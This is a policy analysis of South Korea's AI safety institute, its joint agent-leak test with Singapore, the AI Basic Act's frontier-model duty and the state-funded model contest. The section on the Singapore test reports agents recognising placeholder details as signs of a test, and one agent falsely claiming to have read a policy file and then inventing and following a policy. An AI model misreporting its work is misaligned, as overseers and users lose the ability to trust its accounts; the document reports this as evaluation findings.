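The work covers more serious dangers than offensive language. The ministry says it includes models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Staff demonstrated their evaluation platform to the Electronic Times when the newspaper visited the institute that October. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), its report on the visit, describes tests for dangers to cybersecurity and national security and for what agents do on their own initiative. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national attention, chemical or biological weapons and escape from human oversight, which are the same two that ministers had named in Seoul in 2024.

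The May list still doesn't show whether any of the 42 models came close to posing such a danger. According to ZDNet Korea, people in the industry suspected that the institute kept its scores private partly because they would expose the gap between the leading foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the ministry's model contest. This is anonymous speculation, but the motive is plausible. The secrecy had already led some people to question what the institute was doing.

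The exception was Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. AISI tested it with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, and the ministry announced the results in December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana did better on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Both of those models were about a year and a half old by then, and neither was close to the frontier. They may have been fair comparisons for a model of Kanana's class, but they were also very easy ones for a first publication.

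The ministry told Money Today that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and cited the evaluation of Kanana as evidence that Korea was ahead. It counted two British projects, both joint with the United States, and none by Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia. CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month earlier.

AISI also continues the Korean habit of technology foresight by publishing a quarterly forecast of where AI safety is heading. According to Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), staff extract key words from three months of news coverage, map which words occur together, and calculate how central each word is, for instance by whether it links to other central words or lies on the paths between them. Experts use the results to write three scenarios. In the fourth forecast, from May 2026, "governance" ranked first on all three measures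 of centrality, which Korea AISI interpreted as a shift in the debate from who leads on AI safety to how to make it work. Because the method measures what journalists are writing about, it cannot detect what the next model will be able to do.

### The joint test with Singapore

The institute's most detailed public work is a test of AI agents that it ran with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Both belong to an international network of ten such bodies, founded in November 2024. They had already taken part in the network's third joint exercise, which covered data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The two institutes then looked more closely at leaks, testing whether an agent would expose private information during ordinary office work, with no attacker trying to trick it.

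In one task, an agent had to give two new employees the information they needed for their jobs from their predecessors' files, without passing on sensitive information in those files. Other tasks involved refunds, meetings, blog posts and flight bookings. The agent reasoned about what to do, used a tool such as email or a database, read the result and repeated these steps. A second language model played the user and answered the agent's questions.

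The two institutes shared the scenarios but built separate test environments, mostly with local copies of real office software. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the testers tried to make these environments convincing. In earlier tests, agents had seen addresses like bob@example.com and concluded that the situation was not real. The testers therefore replaced placeholder names, disguised the addresses of local websites, and left irrelevant files in place so that the agent had to choose what to open.

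Another language model graded each run on five to fifteen yes-or-no criteria. Some were about correctness and others about safety, such as whether the agent had put a password-like access key in an email. If the agent never sent the email, the grading model marked that criterion "not applicable", so that the agent got no credit for avoiding a mistake it had no chance to make.

Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for 660 runs in total. Model A was large and closed, model B large and open-weight, and model C smaller and open-weight. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the results without naming the models.

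| Model and institute | Runs that met every safety criterion | Runs that met every safety and correctness criterion | Safety criteria that never applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore | 57% | 39% | 5% |
| A, Korea | 35% | 8% | 16% |
| B, Singapore | 36% | 14% | 12% |
| B, Korea | 13% | 3% | 18% |
| C, Singapore | 14% | 2% | 26% |
| C, Korea | 3% | 0% | 82% |

Even the best model leaked or mishandled something in a large share of its runs. Baek and colleagues report that in Singapore's runs of one scenario, two models met every correctness criterion every time but never met all the safety criteria. Agents also made false claims about their work. One could not open the file containing the company's data-sharing policy, but it said it had read the file, invented a policy and followed that.

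In the Korean runs, models B and C each satisfied about 60% of the safety criteria that applied to them. But model C usually failed before it reached the risky step, so its score came from 47 checks, compared with 365 for model B. A regulator that based a rule on such tests and looked only at the percentage, ignoring the last column of the table, would rate model C as safe as the much more capable model B.

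The two institutes ranked the models in the same order but got very different scores. Model A completed a task correctly and safely nearly five times as often in Singapore as in Korea, a difference that Singapore AISI attributes to the test environments and the software around the model. People who rechecked a tenth of the runs also disagreed with the model judge on 18% of the safety criteria at both institutes. Sometimes the judge had counted an agent merely reading private data as a leak. Testers can learn a lot from results like these, but a ministry could hardly fine a company based on them, because the company could ask for the other institute's test. Companies had no such option with the CDMA certification test, which had no competing version.

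The full report, published on 15 June 2026, added a twelfth task and a finer classification of leaks. ZDNet Korea called it practically the first AISI publication with detailed figures and recommendations. The report is careful work on a problem that companies will face every day, but that problem is very different from the risk of biological weapons.

### Agreements with foreign developers

In 2026 Korea signed agreements with three foreign AI developers. In April the ministry signed one with Google DeepMind on safety frameworks and testing methods. AISI signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. Digital Today reported that the two will share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields and jointly test for false or unsafe answers using AISI's Korean-language data. The next day the ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic on misuse risks in Korean, the testing of autonomous agents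 and the exchange of cyber threat information.

The Korean-language work fills a gap. A model can behave safely in English and less safely in Korean, Kim told 김, so a score from a foreign test doesn't establish how it will treat Korean users. A developer in California has limited reason to check this thoroughly, and AISI is well placed to do so.

But the agreements have not so far given the institute access to models before release. The ministry confirmed in August, after all three were in place, that no pre-release evaluation had happened, and Kim was still asking for access in November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all take part in CAISI's pre-release tests in the United States, along with Microsoft and xAI, according to Money Today, so they are evidently willing to show unreleased models to a government.

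### A safety body in an industrial laboratory

ETRI gives AISI experienced engineers and a working laboratory, which a new regulator would have struggled to find. The test with Singapore needed people who could set up databases, code repositories and mail systems, which is ordinary work at a laboratory like ETRI. ETRI also gives AISI the kind of closeness to industry that Evans's theory favours.

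Companies may also be more willing to give access to a research partner than to an inspector. Kakao agreed to the publication of its results, though this was easier to accept because they were good. Kim has asked the government for a test centre, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could use the institute's computers and tools. A small firm could then test whether its model can break into a computer system without putting real systems at risk.

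The drawback of this closeness is that the institute may come to see its job as helping products to sell. One of Korea AISI's aims is "empowering Korean AI companies to enhance their competitiveness and expand globally". Kim wants other countries to recognise Korean test results so that companies need not repeat the tests, and says that testing at home must not become another burden. Participants at a round table in October 2026 urged Korea to treat safety as a selling point in world markets as well as a matter of compliance, according to the Electronic Times' *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야* (2026).

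This approach works well for many faults. A company that buys an office agent doesn't want it to email everyone's salary to a supplier, so a test for leaks serves the buyer, the seller and the public. The approach fails when the harm falls on somebody who is not a customer. Kim's own main warning in the November interview was that people who never use AI can become its victims, because an agent working for someone else may harm them. Those people can't put pressure on the seller by refusing to buy. Neither can the potential victims of an AI-assisted biological attack, and a buyer comparing two models may even prefer the one that refuses fewer requests.

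The institute is trying to hear from the public more directly. In November it and the ministry recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangerous behaviour, whose reports AISI will check and pass on to companies. It also hopes to open a public reporting portal in early 2027. Kim wants companies to log their agents' instructions and actions so that investigators can establish the cause of an accident. The volunteers and the portal should help with harms that people notice, but they can do little about dangers that must be found before release.

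AISI's independence from the ministry is the harder problem. The ministry funds ETRI and has redirected it before, ending ETRI's work on third-generation mobile systems in 1999. It also runs the contest for state-backed AI models, for which AISI carried out the safety evaluation. If one of those models did badly, AISI's staff would have to report the failure to the ministry that had chosen and paid for it. There is no public evidence that the ministry has suppressed or softened a finding, but most scores remain private, so outsiders could not tell if it had.

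Moving AISI out of ETRI would not solve this if it still reported to the same minister. Giving AISI a legal right to test models and publish the results would do more. The ministry may not need a new law for Korean companies, because it could make early testing a condition of receiving state-funded computing equipment. That condition would not reach OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The British institute

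Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has also relied on voluntary access and cannot block a release, but it does get models early. According to Money Today, OpenAI gave it a new model before launch, and the institute tested whether the model could complete a 32-stage attack on a simulated corporate network. The model succeeded in two of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the same attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

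Money is part of the explanation. The British institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly five times what the Korean ministry plans to spend in 2027 on all of its AI safety and trust work. It also had more than a hundred technical staff. Britain started a year earlier, and several leading developers have large offices in London, so its testers knew the companies before Korea had an institute.

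The British institute sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI. An institute can therefore test models seriously before release even when its parent department has an interest in the industry's growth. But the British department did not run a national contest to build frontier models and then ask its own institute to examine the entrants.

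## The legal safety duty for the largest AI models, 2025 to January 2026

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act is the part of Korean law aimed at frontier AI. It requires developers of the largest systems to do some of what companies had voluntarily promised at the Seoul summit, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). Parliament passed the Act in December 2024 without setting the numerical threshold that determines which systems are covered. The ministry and its agencies spent 2025 settling that threshold and many of the practical details. The president signed the Enforcement Decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act came into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology closes consultation*.

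### The text of Article 32

Park translates the article in full. It requires a company to identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's whole life, and to set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents. The company must submit the results of both to the minister, who must publish the detailed methods in a notice.

The system's whole life includes the time before release. During training, a developer might test whether a model can break into computer networks, add safeguards if the model can, and then watch for misuse after release. If somebody used the model in an attack anyway, the company would need people and procedures to detect the attack and respond.

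Article 32 does not define how much risk is acceptable. In Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below a threshold they had set themselves. The Korean law has no such condition, so a developer could find a serious danger, take some measures against it, report them and release the model. MSIT would then have to argue that the measures were inadequate without a legal standard to judge them by. However, Article 32 requires companies to send their test results to the government, which the Seoul commitments did not.

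According to Park, the article follows the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and draws partly on SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed. California later passed a milder law, which took effect in January 2026.

### The decree's three tests

Under the decree, a system falls under the safety duty if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of computing to train it.
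- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its level of risk could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Systems that meet these criteria are called high-performance AI. According to MSIT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ministry considered foreign rules and the pace of technology when it chose the 10²⁶ threshold. California uses the same threshold, while the EU's is 10²⁵, a tenth as high.

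The Act's only condition for the Article 32 duty is that a system's training compute reach the standard in the decree. The ministry added the other two conditions, which can only exempt systems from the duty. If a developer built a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, MSIT could not apply Article 32 to it on the grounds that it was dangerous. The government would have to amend the decree and lower the threshold for everyone. A decree may also lack the authority to add conditions that the Act doesn't mention, but a court may never rule on this, since the companies most likely to challenge a rule benefit from this one.

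Some accounts misstate the threshold as a speed. In the English version of its press release, MSIT gives it as 10²⁶ floating-point operations "per second" in the main text, but correctly gives a total in the annex. Min makes the same mistake in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article about the first draft of the decree.

An AI chip of the kind that companies used for training in 2025 performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a speed of 10²⁶ operations a second would take about 100 billion chips. A rich company could reach a total of 10²⁶ operations, since 100,000 of these chips running at 40% of their top speed would perform that many in about 29 days.

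### Which models are large enough

For EXAONE 4.0, a language model released in July 2025, LG AI Research disclosed both of the numbers that the estimate *C* ≈ 6*ND* requires. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, and LG trained it on about 14 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.7 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about 1/37 of the 10²⁶ threshold. LG would have needed to train a model of this size on about 520 trillion tokens to reach it.

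Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. The formula counts only those active parameters. If a model has 500 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training compute is about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than EXAONE 4.0 took. Counting all 500 billion parameters would give 3 × 10²⁵, nearly seventeen times the correct figure.

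A model with a trillion active parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Park cites March 2026 estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Park concludes that no Korean model reaches the threshold and that only a few American ones probably do, but calls the forecasts speculative. They are unavoidably so because the leading American developers rarely publish their training compute.

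On these estimates, the compute test covers xAI and OpenAI, and possibly a few other foreign developers. It is less clear which of their models also meet the other conditions. OpenAI could argue, for example, that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, no longer uses state-of-the-art technology. The safety duty could therefore stop covering a model as it ages, even if the model can still do as much harm.

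### Computation at run time

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute longer for each answer. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem fifty times and keep the best result. None of this adds to the training total. Park argues that this run-time computation now matters as much to a model's abilities as training does, and that MSIT should reconsider the threshold. Park cites a 2025 paper by Charlie Snell and colleagues that found extra run-time computation can help more than extra parameters on reasoning tasks.

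*추론의 시대, AI 구조 전환과 기술패권 전망*, a 2026 report on AI and technological power by a researcher at ETRI, opens with a section on the shift from competing over the scale of training to competing over running models. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. So training compute is no longer a very good guide to which models are more capable, even within one company.

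The objection is right, but a threshold for run-time computation would be very hard to write. The developer doesn't know in advance how long customers will leave a model working, and can't control this if the model is open-weight. The amount of computation used in training is at least fixed before release. A better fix might be to lower the compute threshold and then test what the models above it can do. To run those tests, the AI Safety Institute would need early access to models, which it still lacks.

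In the Korean edition of its report on the Act, the Washington think tank ITIF expects compute thresholds, like the rules on labels and high-impact AI, to create administrative work for companies without making them much more accountable. Whether this is true of Article 32 depends mainly on what the ministry does with the results it receives. The paperwork is useful if officials with technical help read the results closely and ask questions.

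### How the ministry wrote the rules

MSIT gave the drafting of the guidelines to public bodies that it already used for technology policy. It announced the project on 15 January 2025, six days before the government promulgated the Act, and set up a task force of about 80 experts to help. The AI Safety Institute took on the safety guideline. The National Information Society Agency, which had drafted the law itself, wrote the guideline on identifying high-impact AI. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, took on the guidelines on transparency and on the duties of high-impact AI companies, and a state think tank on the information society took on the one on impact assessments.

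In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on parliament's science committee, introduced a bill with other members to delay enforcement by three years. Supporters of a delay worried that Korea would be out of step with other countries, which were moving towards lighter rules, and that companies would not know what to do. The National Human Rights Commission urged caution about any delay. The bill failed to win enough support in the committee, and in July MSIT denied reports that it had decided on a delay.

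The ministry showed a draft decree to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025. On 17 September it added two draft notices and five draft guidelines and asked the public for comments on the whole package. The formal consultation on a revised decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. The ministry had avoided a formal consultation for the law itself.

According to Park, the civil society groups that had wanted a stricter law used their comments to call for genuine consultation and better protection of citizens from AI's risks, and the Human Rights Commission asked for changes to the decree to protect human dignity. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, asked the ministry not to require outside certification and to clarify its investigative powers. Park writes that the government considered the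 American companies' views carefully, partly because of Korea's alliance with the United States and the risk of trade disputes.

The government had little time to act on late comments. MSIT accepted comments on the whole package until 21 January 2026, the day the president signed the decree. Companies got most of the final guidelines the next day, when the duties began. In its action plan, the National AI Strategy Committee conceded that developers should have had enough time to prepare after the final rules came out. It said the government had considered a delay but faced practical difficulties, such as the need to consult parliament.

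### The Safety Assurance Guideline

The guideline that the AI Safety Institute prepared is the fullest official account of how to comply with Article 32. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the law firm Baker Botts' summary of the September 2025 drafts, describes the guideline as a set of methods, examples and forms. It covers good practice in monitoring systems, red-teaming and handling accidents. A developer should monitor its system in real time, decide in advance how to grade the severity of an incident, and be ready to stop or roll back a release.

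The draft guideline also offers several ways to measure training compute, including a theoretical estimate such as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, statistical evidence, and hardware logs, which record how many chips ran and for how long. The results can differ because logs would include a training run that crashed halfway and had to start again, while the formula would leave it out. This makes no difference to LG, at a thirty-seventh of the threshold, but it could decide whether a developer at 1.1 × 10²⁶ has any duties.

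Park calls the final guideline's requirements rigorous and suited to the particular risks of frontier AI, but says they are broad and ambiguous enough to need refining.

Like other ministry guidelines, this one does not bind companies. It still has some force in practice, because an MSIT official deciding whether a company had mitigated its risks would naturally consult it first.

Article 32 requires the minister to publish the binding details in a notice. The September 2025 draft required a developer to submit its results within three months of confirmation, presumably that its system fell under the duty. The developer had to report again within a month of a material change or a newly discovered risk, within seven days of a serious incident, and once a year. The three-month deadline for the first report would have allowed a developer to put its model on sale long before MSIT saw any results.

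The Act came into force without this notice. BSA's *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) show that MSIT was still consulting on a draft seven months later. So from January 2026 companies had a binding duty to manage risks and submit results, but the instructions for doing so were only advisory.

### What the draft notice would add

The August 2026 version of the notice was stricter about accidents than the previous year's. A company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and fifteen days to explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat. BSA objected that fifteen days is often too short to find out why a complex system failed. It also pointed out that California usually allows fifteen days for the first report and requires one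 within 24 hours only where death or serious injury is imminent.

BSA had a better argument about the draft's definition of a safety incident. An event counts if a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights becomes real, whether or not the harm is severe. Korea's constitution protects many fundamental rights, including property and reputation, so a chatbot's false statement about somebody might qualify. BSA warned that a company that had to report every risk that came true might protect itself by assessing fewer risks. Its members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition, but the incentive is real and would undermine a rule meant to make developers look for danger.

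Under the draft notice, all computation related to training counts towards the total, including fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model. If a company makes substantial changes to someone else's model and those changes bring a system under Article 32, that company takes on the whole duty.

A foreign developer could release an open-weight model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁶. If a Korean company then added 5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice what EXAONE 4.0 took in total, the sum would pass the threshold. If the system met the other conditions, the Korean company would have to assess risks over the system's whole life, including training it had no part in. The original developer, which knows far more about the model, would have no duty under the article. BSA proposed limiting the second company's responsibility to the risks created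 by its own changes. That would be fairer, but nobody would have to assess the original model unless its developer became responsible for the remaining risks.

The draft lets a company leave out computation that did not materially contribute to a model's performance. According to BSA, it does not define a material contribution or a substantial change. Both terms matter most to developers near the threshold, who also have the strongest reason to interpret them in their own favor.

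BSA asked MSIT to hold the notice back until a working group had finished reviewing the Act.

### From a breach to a fine

If MSIT suspects that a developer of high-performance AI has not assessed its model's risks and has sent the ministry nothing, it can investigate. If it confirms a breach, it can issue a corrective order requiring the company to repair the breach or stop what it is doing. MSIT can impose a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, only if the company ignores the order.

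A company can be fined more quickly for failing to tell users they are dealing with AI than for failing to check whether a frontier model is dangerous. The table combines descriptions from Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, Park, and the law firm Cooley.

| Breach | Can MSIT fine the company directly? |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance about high-impact or generative AI | Yes |
| Not appointing a local representative, for foreign companies that need one | Yes |
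| Refusing an MSIT inspection | Yes |
| Not managing the risks of high-performance AI, or not submitting results | No, only for ignoring an order |
| Neglecting the duties for high-impact AI | No, only for ignoring an order |
| Not making an effort to assess high-impact AI's effect on people's rights | No, and MSIT cannot issue an order either |

There is a case for ordering a company to correct a violation before fining it. Whether a developer has mitigated a risk well enough is a matter of judgement, and a company that misread a vague guideline deserves a chance to fix its mistake. This approach is much harder to defend when a company submits nothing at all, since officials can establish that as easily as a missing notice to users.

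The maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of training. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, the month-long run on 100,000 chips would cost about $140 million, and the fine would pay for about six minutes of it. Other jurisdictions allow far larger penalties.

An order to suspend a service could hurt a company much more than a fine, because it would cut the company off from Korean customers. According to Cooley, a service can be suspended if it threatens safety. Large businesses tend to obey such orders even when the fine for ignoring them is small, because they have contracts, staff and a reputation in the country. The order would have much less effect on a developer that earns little in Korea.

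The ministry may also have trouble finding someone to give the order to. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won or an average of a million daily users in Korea. According to Park, a past fine under the Act also triggers the requirement. OpenAI and its largest rivals easily meet the revenue test, but a young foreign laboratory that released a powerful open-weight model might not meet any of these conditions.

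### The grace period

MSIT decided to impose hardly any of these penalties during an initial grace period. Min quotes September 2025 documents in which the ministry called for this period to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". In November the ministry set the period at a minimum of one year and promised a help desk, expert advice and money towards verification, certification and impact assessments.

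The grace period also limits investigations. Park reports that MSIT will open them only in cases with significant consequences, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. This is reasonable for most of the Act, because a start-up that puts its AI label in the wrong place needs advice more than an investigation.

The grace period fits Article 32 badly because assessments of frontier models are meant to find dangers before anyone gets hurt. A developer that skips the assessment may cause no visible harm for years, and MSIT would normally have no reason to investigate. Small companies need time to learn the rules, but the few developers with models above 10²⁶ operations had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and some had whole departments for the work. The ministry could have kept the grace period for everyone else and asked those developers for their assessment results from the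 first day.

### All roar, no bite?

Min, a privacy specialist, concluded from the September draft that the government had made the Act's regulatory side largely symbolic. Min cited the grace period, the small fines, a compute threshold that few models would reach and the high threshold for requiring a local representative. The government had also added the word "strategy" to the name of the presidential AI committee, which Min took as a sign that it put growth before oversight. Min thought only privacy law still had real enforcement power.

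This argument has some merit, since the privacy regulator punished the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda in 2021, long before Korea had an AI law. But privacy law protects personal data, and someone could use a model to design a pathogen without using any personal data. Min also wrote of a "multi-year" grace period before the ministry had set its length.

Park disagrees with Min about the frontier duty. According to Park, the ministry tried to shrink the Act throughout the rulemaking but hardly touched Article 32 because it applies to so few developers. The guideline kept the demanding requirements that the drafters had intended. Min and Park are mostly judging different things. Min is right about the penalties and the small number of companies covered, but a company within the duty does face serious requirements on paper, as Park argues. However, Park gives too little weight to the two extra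 conditions in the decree, which narrowed a duty that parliament had tied to computing alone.

The rules on high-impact AI are an example of this softening. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law, lists ten areas in which an AI system can count as high-impact, including energy, medical devices, hiring and loans, and school assessment. The law also lets the government add other areas by decree, but according to Min, the ministry chose not to add any.

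The guideline on high-impact AI then narrowed the existing areas. Parliament had listed hiring, but the guideline covers only fully automated hiring, so a company is not covered if a person takes a real part in the decision. It also covers only the highest-risk class of medical devices. The decree exempts self-driving cars, digital medical products and some other systems from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws for their own sectors. MSIT acknowledged that very few uses apart from highly autonomous cars currently qualify as high-impact, and described the rules as preparation for future risks.

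The ministry also changed who owes the duties and whom they protect. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that buys an AI system to choose among job applicants has duties towards those applicants. MSIT's guidelines instead treat the company as a "user" of AI, whom the developer and the reseller have to protect. An applicant whom the system wrongly rejects is not a user and gets little protection from Korea's Act. Park blames this partly on the law's wording and partly on the ministry's effort to spare ordinary businesses. Park also thinks that the ministry, with its roots in telecoms regulation, was used to thinking of the public as customers.

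The narrower rules were also unclear. Kyoungjin Choi, the Gachon University law professor, singled out the definition of high-impact AI in comments to Financial News (2026), saying "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation". Park adds that the guidelines leave open whether a general-purpose model counts as high-impact AI when a customer uses it for hiring or medicine. Until MSIT answers that, the developer of a frontier model cannot be sure which parts of the Act apply.

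The ministry probably treated the two duties differently more because of who would have to comply than because it considered one danger greater than the other. Strict rules for high-impact AI would have affected hospitals, banks, employers and start-ups across Korea, and many of them had complained. Article 32 required nothing of Korean companies in January 2026, because none had a model near the threshold. The ministry could therefore keep a demanding duty for frontier AI without holding back the industry it was trying to build, at least until one of the Korean developers it supported trained a model large enough to be covered.

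## State-funded Korean AI models, 2025 to 2026

When the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, no Korean company had a model large enough to fall under the law's safety duty, but the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) was already helping several of them build larger ones. In August 2025 it had chosen five teams for a contest to develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other services. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. The state supplied training data and GPUs, the chips that train AI models. To keep this support, a team had to pass an evaluation roughly every six months.

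The original target of Korea's sovereign model project was a model about 95% as good as the world's best, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The official AI plan for 2026 to 2028, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has twelve strategic fields. These include "securing AI models" and regulatory reform, but none has safety in its name.

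As designed, the contest closely matches the conditional support that Amsden described. The state gives rival companies scarce equipment and takes it away from the weakest.

### Naver's elimination

MSIT announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Digital Today describes a 100-point scale, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinion of ten outside experts and 25 for users. The experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. LG came first overall. NC AI scored poorly on benchmarks and was eliminated.

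Naver Cloud scored enough points to advance, but the ministry eliminated it too, because its model was not independent enough. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, the problem was the weights of an encoder, a component that turns inputs such as images into a form the rest of the model can process. Teams could use open-source designs, but they had to reset a model's weights and train it from scratch. The ministry wanted models that Korea could keep developing and running whatever a foreign company or government did.

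The original plan was to drop one team, but the ministry dropped two, including the owner of the country's largest search engine, for failing a condition that good scores could not offset. The decision is the best evidence from the contest that the Korean state can still take something valuable away from a powerful company.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the two eliminated teams had ten days to appeal and could also compete for a new fourth place. That place went to Motif Technologies, a small start-up.

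### Motif's elimination

The second round ended on 18 August 2026. The scores below come from Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that the ministry controls, ran one of the two benchmark tests.

| Test and maximum points | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
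| NIA benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The export targets of the 1970s were hard to fake. The closest equivalent in this contest is the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that compares models worldwide. Motif easily won the part of the contest based on this index, but it still lost its place.

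The ministry said Motif's model was less usable than the others. Motif objected that users may have preferred famous companies if they knew who had made each model. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the public panel had not affected the outcome (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). That is correct for the public panel alone. If it had scored Motif and LG equally, LG would still have finished 1.3 points ahead. But the two user panels together gave LG 4.8 points more than Motif, and LG finished only 3.2 points ahead overall. The companies' names could therefore have decided the result if they influenced both panels.

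It makes sense to ask users as well, because a developer can tune a model to do well on a known benchmark without making it much more useful. Some people suspected this had happened in the second round, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

The ministry at first published no scores for individual teams. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation'* (2026) reports that it named the winner of each category on 20 August, after complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded project. A week later Motif asked for the full results to be published, and the ministry published them after the other teams agreed. Four rival companies, including the one in last place, thus accepted publication of their scores. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) could ask companies for the same agreement before it starts testing.

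### Moving targets

MSIT revises the contest's targets every six months and agrees on the criteria with the teams each time. Fixed targets would quickly become useless in AI, and the teams know a lot about which tests are meaningful. But a team is unlikely to suggest a test it expects to fail.

The main target has also slipped. In October 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the aim was to bring the Korean models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. Lee Gyu-lee reports that the government acknowledged how much the field had changed, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared.

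The ministry responded by adding a much larger programme, under which it plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) on Korean frontier models from March 2027, alongside the existing contest. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubted the need for both, since companies and public bodies would choose the better model. Kyoungjin Choi, the Gachon University law professor, pointed out that the first contest had also set out to build a frontier model and asked the government to explain the new programme's purpose. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that the ministry was sceptical about spreading GPUs across several teams and might put everything into one large model.

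As of early December 2026, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the original contest. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

State-funded Korean models are growing. SK Telecom's latest has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and the co-head of LG AI Research said that competing with the leaders requires much larger models (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). The new frontier programme could push one of these models over the AI Basic Act's compute threshold, because its budget is more than twenty times the estimated $140 million in chip rental for a training run of that size, so the first Korean model subject to the Act's safety duty may well be one that the ministry funded.

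### How much safety counted

Safety counted for very little of the score in either round. In the first, NIA and AISI jointly assessed safety and reliability in a test that also covered mathematics, knowledge and long texts, and the whole test was worth 10 points out of 100.

In the second round, the NIA test was worth 15 points and covered eight areas, including "safety" and "social safety". If all eight had counted equally, those two together would have been worth 3.75 points. The weights were probably slightly unequal, because Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom but received fewer points. The best and worst teams' scores on the test differed by only 0.7 points.

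The Artificial Analysis index added nothing on safety. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026) lists its nine tests, which measure skills such as banking tasks, coding, physics and handling long documents, though one test does penalise made-up answers.

AISI's director, Kim Myung-joo, counts the contest's safety evaluation among the institute's achievements, according to a November report by 김. But no team lost support on safety grounds. Naver lost it over independence, NC AI over its benchmark scores, and Motif over usability.

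The ministry disqualified any team that broke the independence rule, however good its model was, but a team with poor safety results could make up the points in mathematics. MSIT could have made safety a minimum condition as well, for instance by refusing to advance any model that gave an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Even if Korean models were too far behind the frontier to be that dangerous, as the ministry might argue, the teams would have passed easily and the rule would already have been in place for later, larger models.

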